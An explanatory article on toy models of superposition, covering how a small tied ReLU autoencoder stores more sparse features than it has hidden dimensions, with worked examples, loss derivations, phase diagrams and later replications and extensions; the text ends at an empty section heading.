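# What it means for a hidden activation to represent an input feature in toy models of superposition

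## What is the toy model of superposition, and what does it call a feature?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and is trained to rebuild the original. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard, 2022) introduced it to find out whether a network can represent more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions. Under some conditions it can, by storing the features along overlapping directions. This is called superposition. Because the experimenters define the input features themselves, they can check any claim about what the network's internal numbers represent against a known answer, which nobody can do for a language model.

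### Neurons, directions and the puzzle of 2022

A neural network is a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The relevant function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For every input, a layer of $m$ neurons produces $m$ activations, which together form an activation vector, a point in $m$-dimensional space.

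A direction in activation space is a list of $m$ numbers, $v$. If $v$ has length one, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation vector $h$ extends along that direction. A single neuron corresponds to a $v$ with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, but most directions mix many neurons. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its hidden layer is usually narrower than the input, so that the network can't just pass everything through. An encoder maps the input to the hidden layer, and a decoder reconstructs the input from it.

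It would be easier to work out how trained networks compute their outputs if each neuron responded to one thing. In an image classifier, one neuron might fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues had found such neurons, but they seemed rare in large language models. Researchers call a neuron that responds to more than one thing polysemantic. The most famous example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has a use for more features than it has neurons. It stores them along overlapping directions, so each neuron responds partly to several features. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejected this explanation for the classic vision examples. That dispute concerns trained networks and doesn't affect the toy model's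 mathematics.

The hypothesis is hard to test on a trained network because no one has a list of the network's features to count. Elhage and colleagues therefore made up the features first and then trained a network on them.

### The data, the network and the loss

The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, and each coordinate $x_i$ is one feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and share the same $S$, which measures sparsity. A feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$. With 20 features and $S = 0.9$, an input has two non-zero entries on average.

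This recipe reflects three beliefs about real data. Most features are rare (few positions in an image contain a dog's head, and few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King). There are far more potentially useful features than neurons. Some features also matter more to the task than others, such as floppy ears when a network must tell dog breeds apart. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues call the choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary and note that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

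The network itself takes one line:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The vector $h$ is the hidden activation, $b$ is a list of $n$ biases, and $x'$ is the reconstruction. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ amounts to adding up its columns, each scaled by one feature value:

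$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n.$$

So when feature $i$ grows, $h$ moves along the column $W_i$, which is that feature's direction. The decoder takes the dot product of $h$ with the same column. Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The leading term is the feature's own contribution. The sum is interference, which other active features add because their directions overlap with $W_i$.

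The bias has two uses. If the column $W_i$ is zero, the network has no information about feature $i$, so its best output is a constant, the average value $p/2$, which $b_i$ can supply. A negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the weighted squared error small:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. In one of the first experiments, Elhage and colleagues used $n = 20$ and $m = 5$, which gives a network with 100 weights and 20 biases. They set $I_i = 0.7^i$, so an error on the last feature adds about a thousandth as much to the loss as the same error on the first. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) later used the same tied autoencoder in *Emergent phases of superposition*, with 10,000 equally important features and active values between 0 and 2.

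For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, $x' = W^T W x + b$, which omits the final ReLU. It behaves much like principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for summarising data in fewer dimensions. It keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data is. Since the ReLU is the only difference between the two versions, it must account for any extra features the nonlinear one stores.

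### A forward pass by hand

Take three features and two hidden dimensions, with all biases zero and these columns:

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad W_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

They are three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-0.5$. These numbers are hand-picked, but Elhage and colleagues did find triangles among the arrangements in their trained models.

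Suppose only the first feature is active, $x = (0.8, 0, 0)$. The encoder gives $h = 0.8\,W_1 = (0.8, 0)$. The decoder's three dot products are $0.8$, $-0.4$ and $-0.4$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the output is $(0.8, 0, 0)$, which matches the input exactly. The linear version would have kept both values of $-0.4$, giving a squared error of $0.32$.

If two features are active at once, with $x = (0.8, 0.4, 0)$, the hidden activation is $0.8\,W_1 + 0.4\,W_2$, or about $(0.6, 0.35)$. The dot products are $0.6$, $0$ and $-0.6$, so the output is $(0.6, 0, 0)$. The output for feature 1 is $0.2$ too low, and the output for feature 2 is $0$ even though feature 2 changed $h$. With all importances equal to 1, the error is $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$.

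### Why the decoder reuses the encoder's weights

The toy model uses $W^T$ as its decoder, although an autoencoder's decoder can have its own matrix. With separate matrices, each feature would have two directions. The encoder would move $h$ along one as the feature grows, and the decoder would take the dot product of $h$ with the other to estimate the feature. The two might not agree after training, so a researcher who asked for "the direction of feature $i$" would have to specify which one. Elhage and colleagues tied the weights for the advantage of "avoiding any ambiguity" on this point.

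*Toy Models of Superposition* also gives two lesser reasons for using $W^T$ to recover the input. It worked in practice, and it would undo $W$ exactly if the columns of $W$ were orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other). More than $m$ columns cannot all be at right angles in $m$ dimensions, but results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggested that the columns would be close to orthonormal.

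Because the toy model's weights are tied, it writes and reads each feature along the same direction by design. In a trained language model, one set of weights writes into an activation and other sets read from it, and no rule forces them to use the same direction. The match in the toy model is therefore no evidence that the directions match in other networks. "Toy Models of Superposition" later unties the weights for a network that computes absolute values, and remarks that the encoder's columns alone no longer show how that network embeds a feature.

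### Why a single hidden coordinate means nothing here

It is tempting to look at the first entry of $h$ and ask what it stands for. In this model the question has no answer. Let $O$ be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, for which $O^T O$ is the identity. Replace $W$ by $OW$. Every hidden activation turns from $h$ to $Oh$, and yet

$$(OW)^T(OW) = W^T O^T O\, W = W^T W.$$

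The output depends on the weights only through $W^T W$ and $b$, so it stays the same for every possible input.

A quarter turn of the worked example takes the column $W_1$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and the hidden activation from $(0.6, 0.35)$ to $(-0.35, 0.6)$. Before the turn, the first hidden coordinate rose one for one with feature 1, but afterwards it does not respond to feature 1. The dot products are still $0.6$, $0$ and $-0.6$. Both networks have the same loss, so the training objective favours neither. The turn preserves the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. The overlap matrix $W^T W$ contains all of these, which is why Elhage and colleagues plot it rather than $W$.

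Other networks allow even more freedom. One can multiply a language model's word embeddings (the vectors it assigns to words) by any invertible matrix $M$ and cancel the change by applying $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow. The tied autoencoder does not allow every invertible $M$, because its decoder must be the transpose of its encoder. If the columns of $W$ span the hidden space, only matrices with $M^T M = I$ leave the output unchanged. Tied weights therefore also fix the angles between features, whereas in an untied network those angles depend partly on an arbitrary choice of $M$.

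A layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes its coordinate axes special, usually an activation function that works on each coordinate separately. For example, the ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and a quarter turn then gives $(0, 1)$. In the opposite order, the turn gives $(1, 1)$ and the ReLU changes nothing. The results differ, so a rotation before the ReLU makes a different network, and it is reasonable to ask whether features line up with the axes, though they need not. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the hidden units of the MLP blocks have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to, has no privileged basis.

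Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis, so the hidden layer of their main model contains no neurons, even though the model is meant to help explain polysemantic neurons. To address this, they also trained a variant whose hidden layer has its own ReLU, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. With ten features and five hidden units, every unit served one feature when the data were dense and several when they were very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, some units served one feature and others several. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task and that training finds ways around it. If the hidden layer has a bias, for example, training makes the biases positive, so the units behave as if the ReLU were not there.

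### Three definitions of a feature

So far a feature has been a coordinate of $x$. That definition is clear enough, but it doesn't help with a network trained on photographs or text. For those networks, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions but weren't fully satisfied with any of them.

Researchers wanted the word "feature" to describe particular properties that they keep finding in different networks, such as curve detectors in vision models. Defining a feature as any function of the input is simple but far too broad for this purpose. If "cat" and "car" are features, so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", and the definition gives no reason to prefer the plain pair to the mixtures.

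A feature could instead be a property that people understand. This definition fits all the examples that had prompted the discussion, but it excludes anything people do not yet understand. If AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, relies on some chemical structure that no chemist has described, it would be strange to deny that the structure is a feature.

The working definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply. In the paper's own results, even very large models can keep a large share of their features in superposition, so no single network size works as a test for all features. The definition has to be applied to each feature separately, by claiming that beyond some size, networks give that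 feature its own neuron. For curves, we can point to existing networks with neurons that detect them. But when someone only suspects that a feature is hidden in polysemantic neurons, the larger network is hypothetical, so the definition can't be used to check the suspicion.

*Toy Models of Superposition* does not have to choose between definitions of a feature, because it stipulates that the features are the coordinates of $x$. It describes $x$ as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature already has its own neuron, so the large-network definition holds by stipulation. The small network has to store those activations in fewer dimensions. The stipulation also has a basis in the data and the network. The coordinates are independently sparse, whereas a mixture such as $x_1 + x_2$ is not independent of $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the output ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.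 The paper can therefore call superposition the "ground truth" of this network, whereas elsewhere it might be just one helpful way of describing the activations. Because the features are known, others have used the toy model to test their methods. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, where the right answer is one piece for each column of $W$.

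The meaning of "feature" has since shifted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Such a feature is inside the network, whereas the toy model's feature $x_i$ is part of the input. Under the 2026 definition, a concept that has no effect on the activations has no feature. In the toy model, $x_i$ is still a feature when $W_i = 0$, but the network does not represent it. Only the toy model's usage lets us ask of each feature whether $h$ represents it.

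### Decomposability and linearity

The toy model is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues split this hypothesis into two assumptions. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on each other's values. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, and that active features together produce the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

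A code can be decomposable without giving each feature its own direction. An appendix to the paper gives a scheme that packs two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, into a single number $t = (\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y)/Z$, where $Z$ is a whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, $t$ is $0.352$. The first decimal place gives $x$ rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining places give $y$. The two numbers can be separated again, so the code is decomposable, but it has only one dimension, so neither number has its own direction. The paper suggests that trained networks probably don't use such schemes much, because most of their computation is linear and they would have to unpack the numbers before working with them.

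Whether a code is linear also depends on what one takes the features to be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on game records from the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple linear readouts fitted to the activations) could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. In the same network, probes fitted to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99% accuracy at one of the middle layers.

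Lee and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with popularizing the phrase and count 612 papers that use it by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. Researchers mean different things by it. In the strong version, every feature that a network uses has a linear direction. Published counterexamples include the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. In the weak version, some features have a linear direction. No experiment can refute this, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of those features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also distinguishes linearity as one-dimensional directions from linearity as addition and scaling, and reports that such circles can arise when a network compresses features that are each perfectly linear. If so, a circle is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears.

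Lee and colleagues' remedy is to make the claim local. Anyone who says that a feature is linearly represented should name the network, the place in it, the feature and the data. They should also say whether they mean that a linear readout can recover the feature there to within a stated error, or that the network's later computation uses it. The first four items are easy to name for the toy model, because it has one hidden layer and its makers specified the features and the data.

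However, the toy model cannot serve as evidence for the hypothesis itself, because its encoder is a matrix and its features are independent by construction, so linearity and decomposability both hold before training begins. A linear encoder also does not guarantee that a feature can be recovered from $h$. The equation $h = x_1 W_1 + \dots + x_n W_n$ holds in all of these networks, even when a feature's column is zero and the feature has no effect on $h$.

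## How does the model store more features than it has dimensions?

Training sets the columns of $W$ only by their effect on the loss, so superposition must arise because it reduces the loss. In the linear version of the model, overlap between columns adds at least as much loss as representing extra features removes. The output ReLU removes part of the loss caused by overlap, and when features are rare enough, sharing dimensions gives a lower total loss than giving each represented feature its own dimension.

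### Benefit and interference in the linear model

Without the ReLU, the error in the output for feature $i$ is

$$x_i - x'_i = (1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)\,x_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j - b_i.$$

The best $b_i$ cancels the average of this error and leaves only its variance. The features are independent, so their variances add. If each has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$L = \sigma^2 \Big[ \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} I_i\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 \Big].$$

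Elhage and colleagues obtained the same two terms by adapting earlier work on how linear networks learn. The first, which they call feature benefit, falls to zero as the column grows to length one. The second, interference, is zero only if all the columns are at right angles to each other. Sparsity affects the loss only through $\sigma^2$ (for uniform active values, $\sigma^2 = p/3 - p^2/4$). Because $\sigma^2$ multiplies the whole loss without moving the minimum, the linear model learns the same solution however sparse the data is.

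With three equally important features and two hidden dimensions, a model that keeps two features at right angles and drops the third has a loss of 1, in units of $\sigma^2$. The triangle from the earlier worked example brings the benefit term to zero, but each of the six ordered pairs of features adds $(-0.5)^2$ to the interference, for a loss of 1.5. Shortening the arrows to a squared length of $2/3$ raises the benefit term to $1/3$ but reduces the interference to $2/3$, so the loss falls to 1. This is the lowest loss the triangle can reach, and it only equals that of the model that drops a feature.

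Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove this for any $n$ and $m$. If all importances are 1, the bracket equals $n - \sum_k (2\lambda_k - \lambda_k^2)$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix $W^T W$ (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes). Each term $2\lambda_k - \lambda_k^2$ equals $1 - (1 - \lambda_k)^2$, so it is at most 1. Since $W$ has only $m$ rows, at most $m$ eigenvalues differ from zero. The loss therefore can't fall below $n - m$, and $m$ features at right angles reach that value. When importances differ, the loss is lowest if the $n - m$ dropped features are the least important ones, so the linear model keeps the top $m$.

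### One active feature at a time

The ReLU makes the loss harder to write down, because the outcome depends on which features are active together. Elhage and colleagues therefore sort the inputs by their number of active features:

$$L = S^n L_0 + p\,S^{n-1} L_1 + p^2 S^{n-2} L_2 + \dots + p^n L_n.$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the expected errors over all sets of exactly $k$ active features. The terms with small $k$ dominate more as the data gets sparser. With 20 features, about 31% of the non-empty inputs have a single active feature at $S = 0.9$, and about 91% do at $S = 0.99$.

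The term $L_0$ covers the empty input and only penalises positive biases. The interesting one is $L_1$:

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i \int_0^1 \big(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + b_i)\big)^2 dx_i + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} I_j \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i\,x_i + b_j)^2\, dx_i.$$

The single sum is the benefit term again. The double sum is the error that feature $i$ causes in the outputs of absent features, whose correct value is zero. In the linear model, overlaps of $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ increase the loss equally because it squares them both. Here, a negative overlap adds nothing to the integral unless the bias $b_j$ is positive. Negative interference therefore doesn't increase the loss when only one feature is active, as in the triangle.

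A positive overlap still increases the loss, but a negative bias can reduce this effect. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the loss for data with exactly one active feature. For an overlap $g > 0$ and a bias $b$ between $-g$ and 0, interference adds $(g + b)^3 / (3g)$ to the loss, which is $g^2/3$ without a bias. A bias of $-g/2$ removes seven eighths of this added loss, and a bias of $-g$ removes all of it. However, the same bias also lowers the output when the feature is present.

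Other nonlinear functions have a similar effect. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed a tied model without biases whose output function is an odd power $t^q$, such as the cube, and whose features take positive and negative values equally often. Cubing shrinks an interference of 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves a signal of 1 unchanged. They measured how much the network reduces the error compared with an output of zero everywhere. Letting features overlap can raise this reduction from order $pm$ to order $p\,m^q$, provided that $n$ is larger than $m^q$ and $p$ is below about $m^{-q}$. Constant factors aside, a cubic network with ten hidden dimensions could serve a thousand very rare features instead of ten. For denser inputs, the upper and lower bounds differ, and the true rate remained unclear in simulations with 6,000 features.

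### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of sharing has two features and one hidden dimension. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for features that are either on (1), with probability $p$, or off (0). The weights are $W = [1, -1]$, an antipodal pair, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. With zero biases, the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

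| Input | Probability | $h$ | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The sign of $h$ shows which feature is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for each. The expected total error is $2p^2$. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and outputting zero for the other has an expected error of $p$, so sharing the dimension is better when $p < 1/2$. At $p = 0.1$, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

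Shi and colleagues note that this overstates the error from dropping a feature, since a network can output the dropped feature's average value. Doing so lowers the error from $p$ to $p(1-p)$, and sharing a dimension then gives less error only when $p$ is below $1/3$. The threshold also depends on the values that active features take. For the toy model's uniform values, the pair's total error is $p^2/3$ and the error from dropping a feature is $p/3 - p^2/4$, so the threshold is $4/7$.

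In each of these versions, the error from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to $p$, because it occurs whenever the feature is active. The error from sharing a dimension is proportional to $p^2$, because it occurs only when two features are active at once. Guo and colleagues extended this argument to every width. They start with $m$ features at right angles and add one more, opposite to one of them. If the features are independent and $p$ is small, this removes error of order $p$ and adds error of only order $p^2$. A network without superposition is therefore never optimal for such data.

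### Five features in two dimensions

In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can be arranged so that no two overlap positively. Placing them in $m$ antipodal pairs, with the pairs at right angles to each other, reaches this limit. In a plane the limit is four directions, so a fifth feature causes positive interference between at least two features.

Five features can be represented in two dimensions by unit-length directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.309, and two more distant features at 144 degrees, with a dot product of $-0.809$. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the outputs are 1 for the feature itself and 0.309 for each neighbour. Adding a bias of $-0.309$ to every output before the ReLU reduces the neighbours' outputs to 0 but also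 lowers the feature's own output to 0.691.

The network can make up for this by scaling its weights and bias. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a weaker goal than reconstruction, which is for the outputs to be non-zero for exactly the active features. It points out that multiplying $W$ by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $b$ by $\alpha$ multiplies every output by $\alpha$, which can turn such a solution into an approximate reconstruction. Here $\alpha = 1/0.691 = 1.447$, so the squared length of each column becomes 1.447 and the bias becomes $-0.447$. An input of 1 now returns $1.447 - 0.447 = 1$, and all the other outputs are zero.

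This compensation is exact only for an input of 1. An input of 0.5 comes back as $0.724 - 0.447$, or about 0.28, and anything up to 0.309 comes back as zero. Elhage and colleagues describe the same compensation in their trained pentagons but give the formula $\lVert W_i \rVert = 1/(1 - b_i)$. That formula doesn't fit the network they define, which returns $\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i$ for an input of 1, so an exact result requires $\lVert W_i \rVert^2 = 1 - b_i$.

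The pentagon with the lowest error lets a little interference through. Averaged over uniform values of the one active feature, the pentagon of unit arrows without biases has a squared error of 0.064, all from the neighbours. The rescaled version removes the interference but still has an error of 0.032, all from shrinkage. Numerically minimising the formula of Chen and colleagues gives a pentagon with a squared length of about 1.37, a bias of about $-0.28$ and an error of 0.016. In this pentagon, an input of 1 returns 1.09, with 0.14 at each neighbour, and an input of 0.5 returns about 0.4.

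Large networks make a similar compromise. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained a version in which the decoder has its own weights. With 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the weight from each feature to its own output was close to 1.29 and every bias was close to $-0.18$. The interference on each output is a sum of many small contributions and behaves like random noise. Most outputs belong to absent features, so keeping that noise below zero reduces the error most. Doing so again distorts the values of the features that are present.

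All of this assumes a single active feature. If two neighbours in the rescaled pentagon are both 1, each adds 0.447 to the other's output, so both outputs are 1.447 instead of 1. The errors are worse if the two active features are 144 degrees apart. Each output is then $1.447 - 1.171 - 0.447$, which is negative, so the network outputs zero for both. The absent feature between them receives 0.447 from each, and after 0.447 is subtracted, its output is 0.447 instead of zero. With $p = 0.05$, these errors are rare because only about 2% of inputs have more than one active feature, while about 20% have exactly one.

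Even so, inputs with several active features affect which shapes training finds. Chen and colleagues calculated the loss for six features in a plane when exactly one is active at a time. It was 0.048 for a hexagon and 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature. Elhage and colleagues, whose inputs can have several active features, report that their models do not arrange six independent features in a hexagon.

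### The first experiments

In their basic experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained several ReLU models on increasingly sparse data. Each model had five hidden dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. On dense data the ReLU model, like the linear one, kept only the five most important features. Its overlap matrix was the identity for those five features and zero elsewhere. Its biases were zero for the features it kept and equal to each feature's average value for the rest.

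As the data became sparser, the ReLU models began to store more features than they had dimensions. The less important features began sharing first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones each had their own dimension. One would expect this order, since a pair's errors add more to the loss when its features are important. At high sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions, and more complicated arrangements with positive overlaps and negative biases replaced the pairs. A larger version with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions behaved in much the same way.

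A smaller experiment with two hidden dimensions shows the same stages. With five features of varying importance and dense data, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, it represented the four most important as two antipodal pairs and left out the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

### The phase diagrams

These experiments change how the model treats many features at once, so Elhage and colleagues isolated a single choice by using a model with two features and one hidden dimension. One feature had an importance of 1. They varied the importance of the other, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions, where the model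 ignores the extra feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features as an antipodal pair.

*Toy Models of Superposition* compares this map with a calculated one. For each combination of sparsity and importance, it calculates the loss of three hand-picked solutions, $W = [1, 0]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$, and marks the one with the lowest loss. The two maps largely agree. The calculated map has sharp boundaries because each solution has its own loss curve, and the best solution changes abruptly where two curves cross. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase change.

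The position of the boundary follows from the error comparison for the antipodal pair. Let the extra feature have importance $I \le 1$, let active values be uniform, and let the network output the average for a feature it drops. Sharing then beats dropping the extra feature when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

At $I = 1$ this gives the earlier threshold of $4/7$. At $I = 0.1$ it gives 0.16, since interfering with an important feature to represent a much less important one is worthwhile only if the two are very rarely active together.

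With three features and two dimensions, the network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared these solutions and again found sharp boundaries in both maps. They left out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane, so the calculated map shows only the best of the solutions they compared.

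They found the same kind of switch between larger shapes. With five equally important features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, the trained solution was a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the pentagon first stretched as the other four features moved into the space that feature gave up. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution became two antipodal pairs, with the fifth feature left out. Training has difficulty moving between shapes, so they fitted each model several times and kept the best result. Shi and colleagues point out that the diagrams from trained models show where training ends up, which may not be the lowest possible loss.

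### The replications

Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on a draft and published the replies with the paper. Three replies describe replications, all using new code written from the draft's description. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, the phase diagrams, and the main plot for equally important features, and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results and some of the later ones on geometry and training "with very little fuss".

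Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the basic results and phase diagrams, then solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, except for the biases. His solution corrects parts of the three-candidate map. The best weights are often close to one of the candidates but not equal to it, and they can change smoothly near the point where the three regions meet, which explains why the trained map is blurred there. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be harder to reach by training. He also found another solution, with both weights of the same sign, for dense and important features. The existence of superposition in this model is therefore very well supported by experiment, but the exact boundaries depend on the activation function and on where training stops.

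### A threshold in the fourth moment

Sparsity is only one property of a feature's distribution. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, looked for the property that decides whether sharing pays, in a model simple enough to solve. Their network does not rebuild its input. It has to compute a single number, the weighted sum of squares $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer squaring units than there are features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $v_i$ plays the part of importance. The expected loss is

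$$L = (\kappa - 1) \sum_i (\lVert W_i \rVert^2 - v_i)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the fourth moment, the average of $x_i^4$. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 this is also its kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

The two sums are again benefit and interference, but their relative weight now depends on the data. At $\kappa = 3$ both have weight 2, the same balance as in the linear autoencoder, and sharing dimensions has no advantage. When $\kappa$ is below 3, interference has more weight, and the best network gives whole dimensions to the features with the largest $v_i$ and nothing to the rest. When $\kappa$ is above 3, benefit has more weight, and features of middling importance share dimensions.

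Sparsity raises the fourth moment, $\kappa$. If a feature is usually zero but still has variance 1, its rare non-zero values must be large, and $\kappa$ grows as $1/p$. When the non-zero values are spread evenly around zero, $\kappa = 1.8/p$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6 and reaches 36 at $p = 0.05$. At that sparsity, with three hidden dimensions and six features, five of them equally important, the sixth feature shares dimensions in the solution of Scherlis and colleagues if its importance is between about 0.09 and 2.3 times that of the others. Below that range the network does not represent the feature, and above it the feature has a dimension to itself.

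The number 3 is specific to this model and doesn't apply to the ReLU autoencoder. The quadratic loss penalizes positive and negative overlaps alike, so all interference adds to the loss. The two models also divide their dimensions differently. When Scherlis and colleagues drew phase diagrams for both, the share of a dimension that a feature received changed smoothly in the quadratic model, while in the autoencoder it stayed close to one half over a large region, as it does in antipodal pairs. In the autoencoder with six features and three dimensions, a feature had to share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. In both models, rarer and more extreme feature values reduce the loss from interference relative to the benefit of representing more features.

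### From partial to full representation

The examples so far have a handful of features, but a network with thousands could in principle store all of them, each with a little interference from the rest. Cowsik and colleagues assume that it does, since they treat all equally common features alike. Guo and colleagues tested this assumption at a range of widths $m$, using their 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average ($p = 0.005$).

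In narrow networks the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. One group had columns with lengths of order one, and the columns of the other group had almost vanished. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As they widened the network, the group with substantial columns grew until it included every feature, which they call full representation. To count the represented features they used the participation ratio

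$$r = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lVert W_i \rVert^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \lVert W_i \rVert^4}.$$

If $k$ columns have the same length and the rest are zero, $r$ is exactly $k$. A shorter column contributes less: two columns of length 1 and one of length 0.5 give $r \approx 2.5$. In the trained networks, $r$ was larger than $m$ at every width, so even the narrow ones used superposition. The fraction $r/n$ rose continuously to 1, without the jumps seen in the small phase diagrams.

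The width at which full representation begins follows from the same comparison as in the antipodal pair. With active values between 0 and 2, dropping a feature costs about $\tfrac{4}{3}p$, whatever the width. If all $n$ features are represented, each costs about

$$\frac{2}{3}\,p^2\,\frac{n}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{p},$$

because the squared overlap between two directions is about $1/m$ on average. Adding a feature also adds interference to all the others, which doubles its effective cost. Setting twice this cost equal to $\tfrac{4}{3}p$ gives the critical width

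$$m^* \approx n\,p\,\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For 10,000 features and $p = 0.005$, this is about 265, or 38 features per dimension. The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the derivation assumes an extreme limit that experiments can't reach. Guo and colleagues found that it incorrectly predicts how $m^*$ changes with the spread of the active values, but that its prediction of how $m^*$ grows with the number of active features matched their trained networks.

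In networks narrower than this width, the loss comes mostly from features that the network ignores, so it is proportional to $p$ and depends only weakly on the width. In wider networks, the loss comes from interference, grows roughly as $p^2$ and falls as $1/m$.

The best bias for an ignored feature is the feature's average value, but in the trained networks the bias usually ended up negative. Once the bias is below zero, the output for that feature is always zero and small changes in the bias don't affect the loss, so training doesn't correct it. The extra error is of order $p^2$ and hardly matters.

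Guo and colleagues also let some features be more common than others. The networks then represented the common features first and the rarest last, so representing every feature required a greater width. But the loss was lower than for equally common features with the same average activity, because the common features took up more of the space and had less interference.

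## Can the weights show whether a feature is represented?

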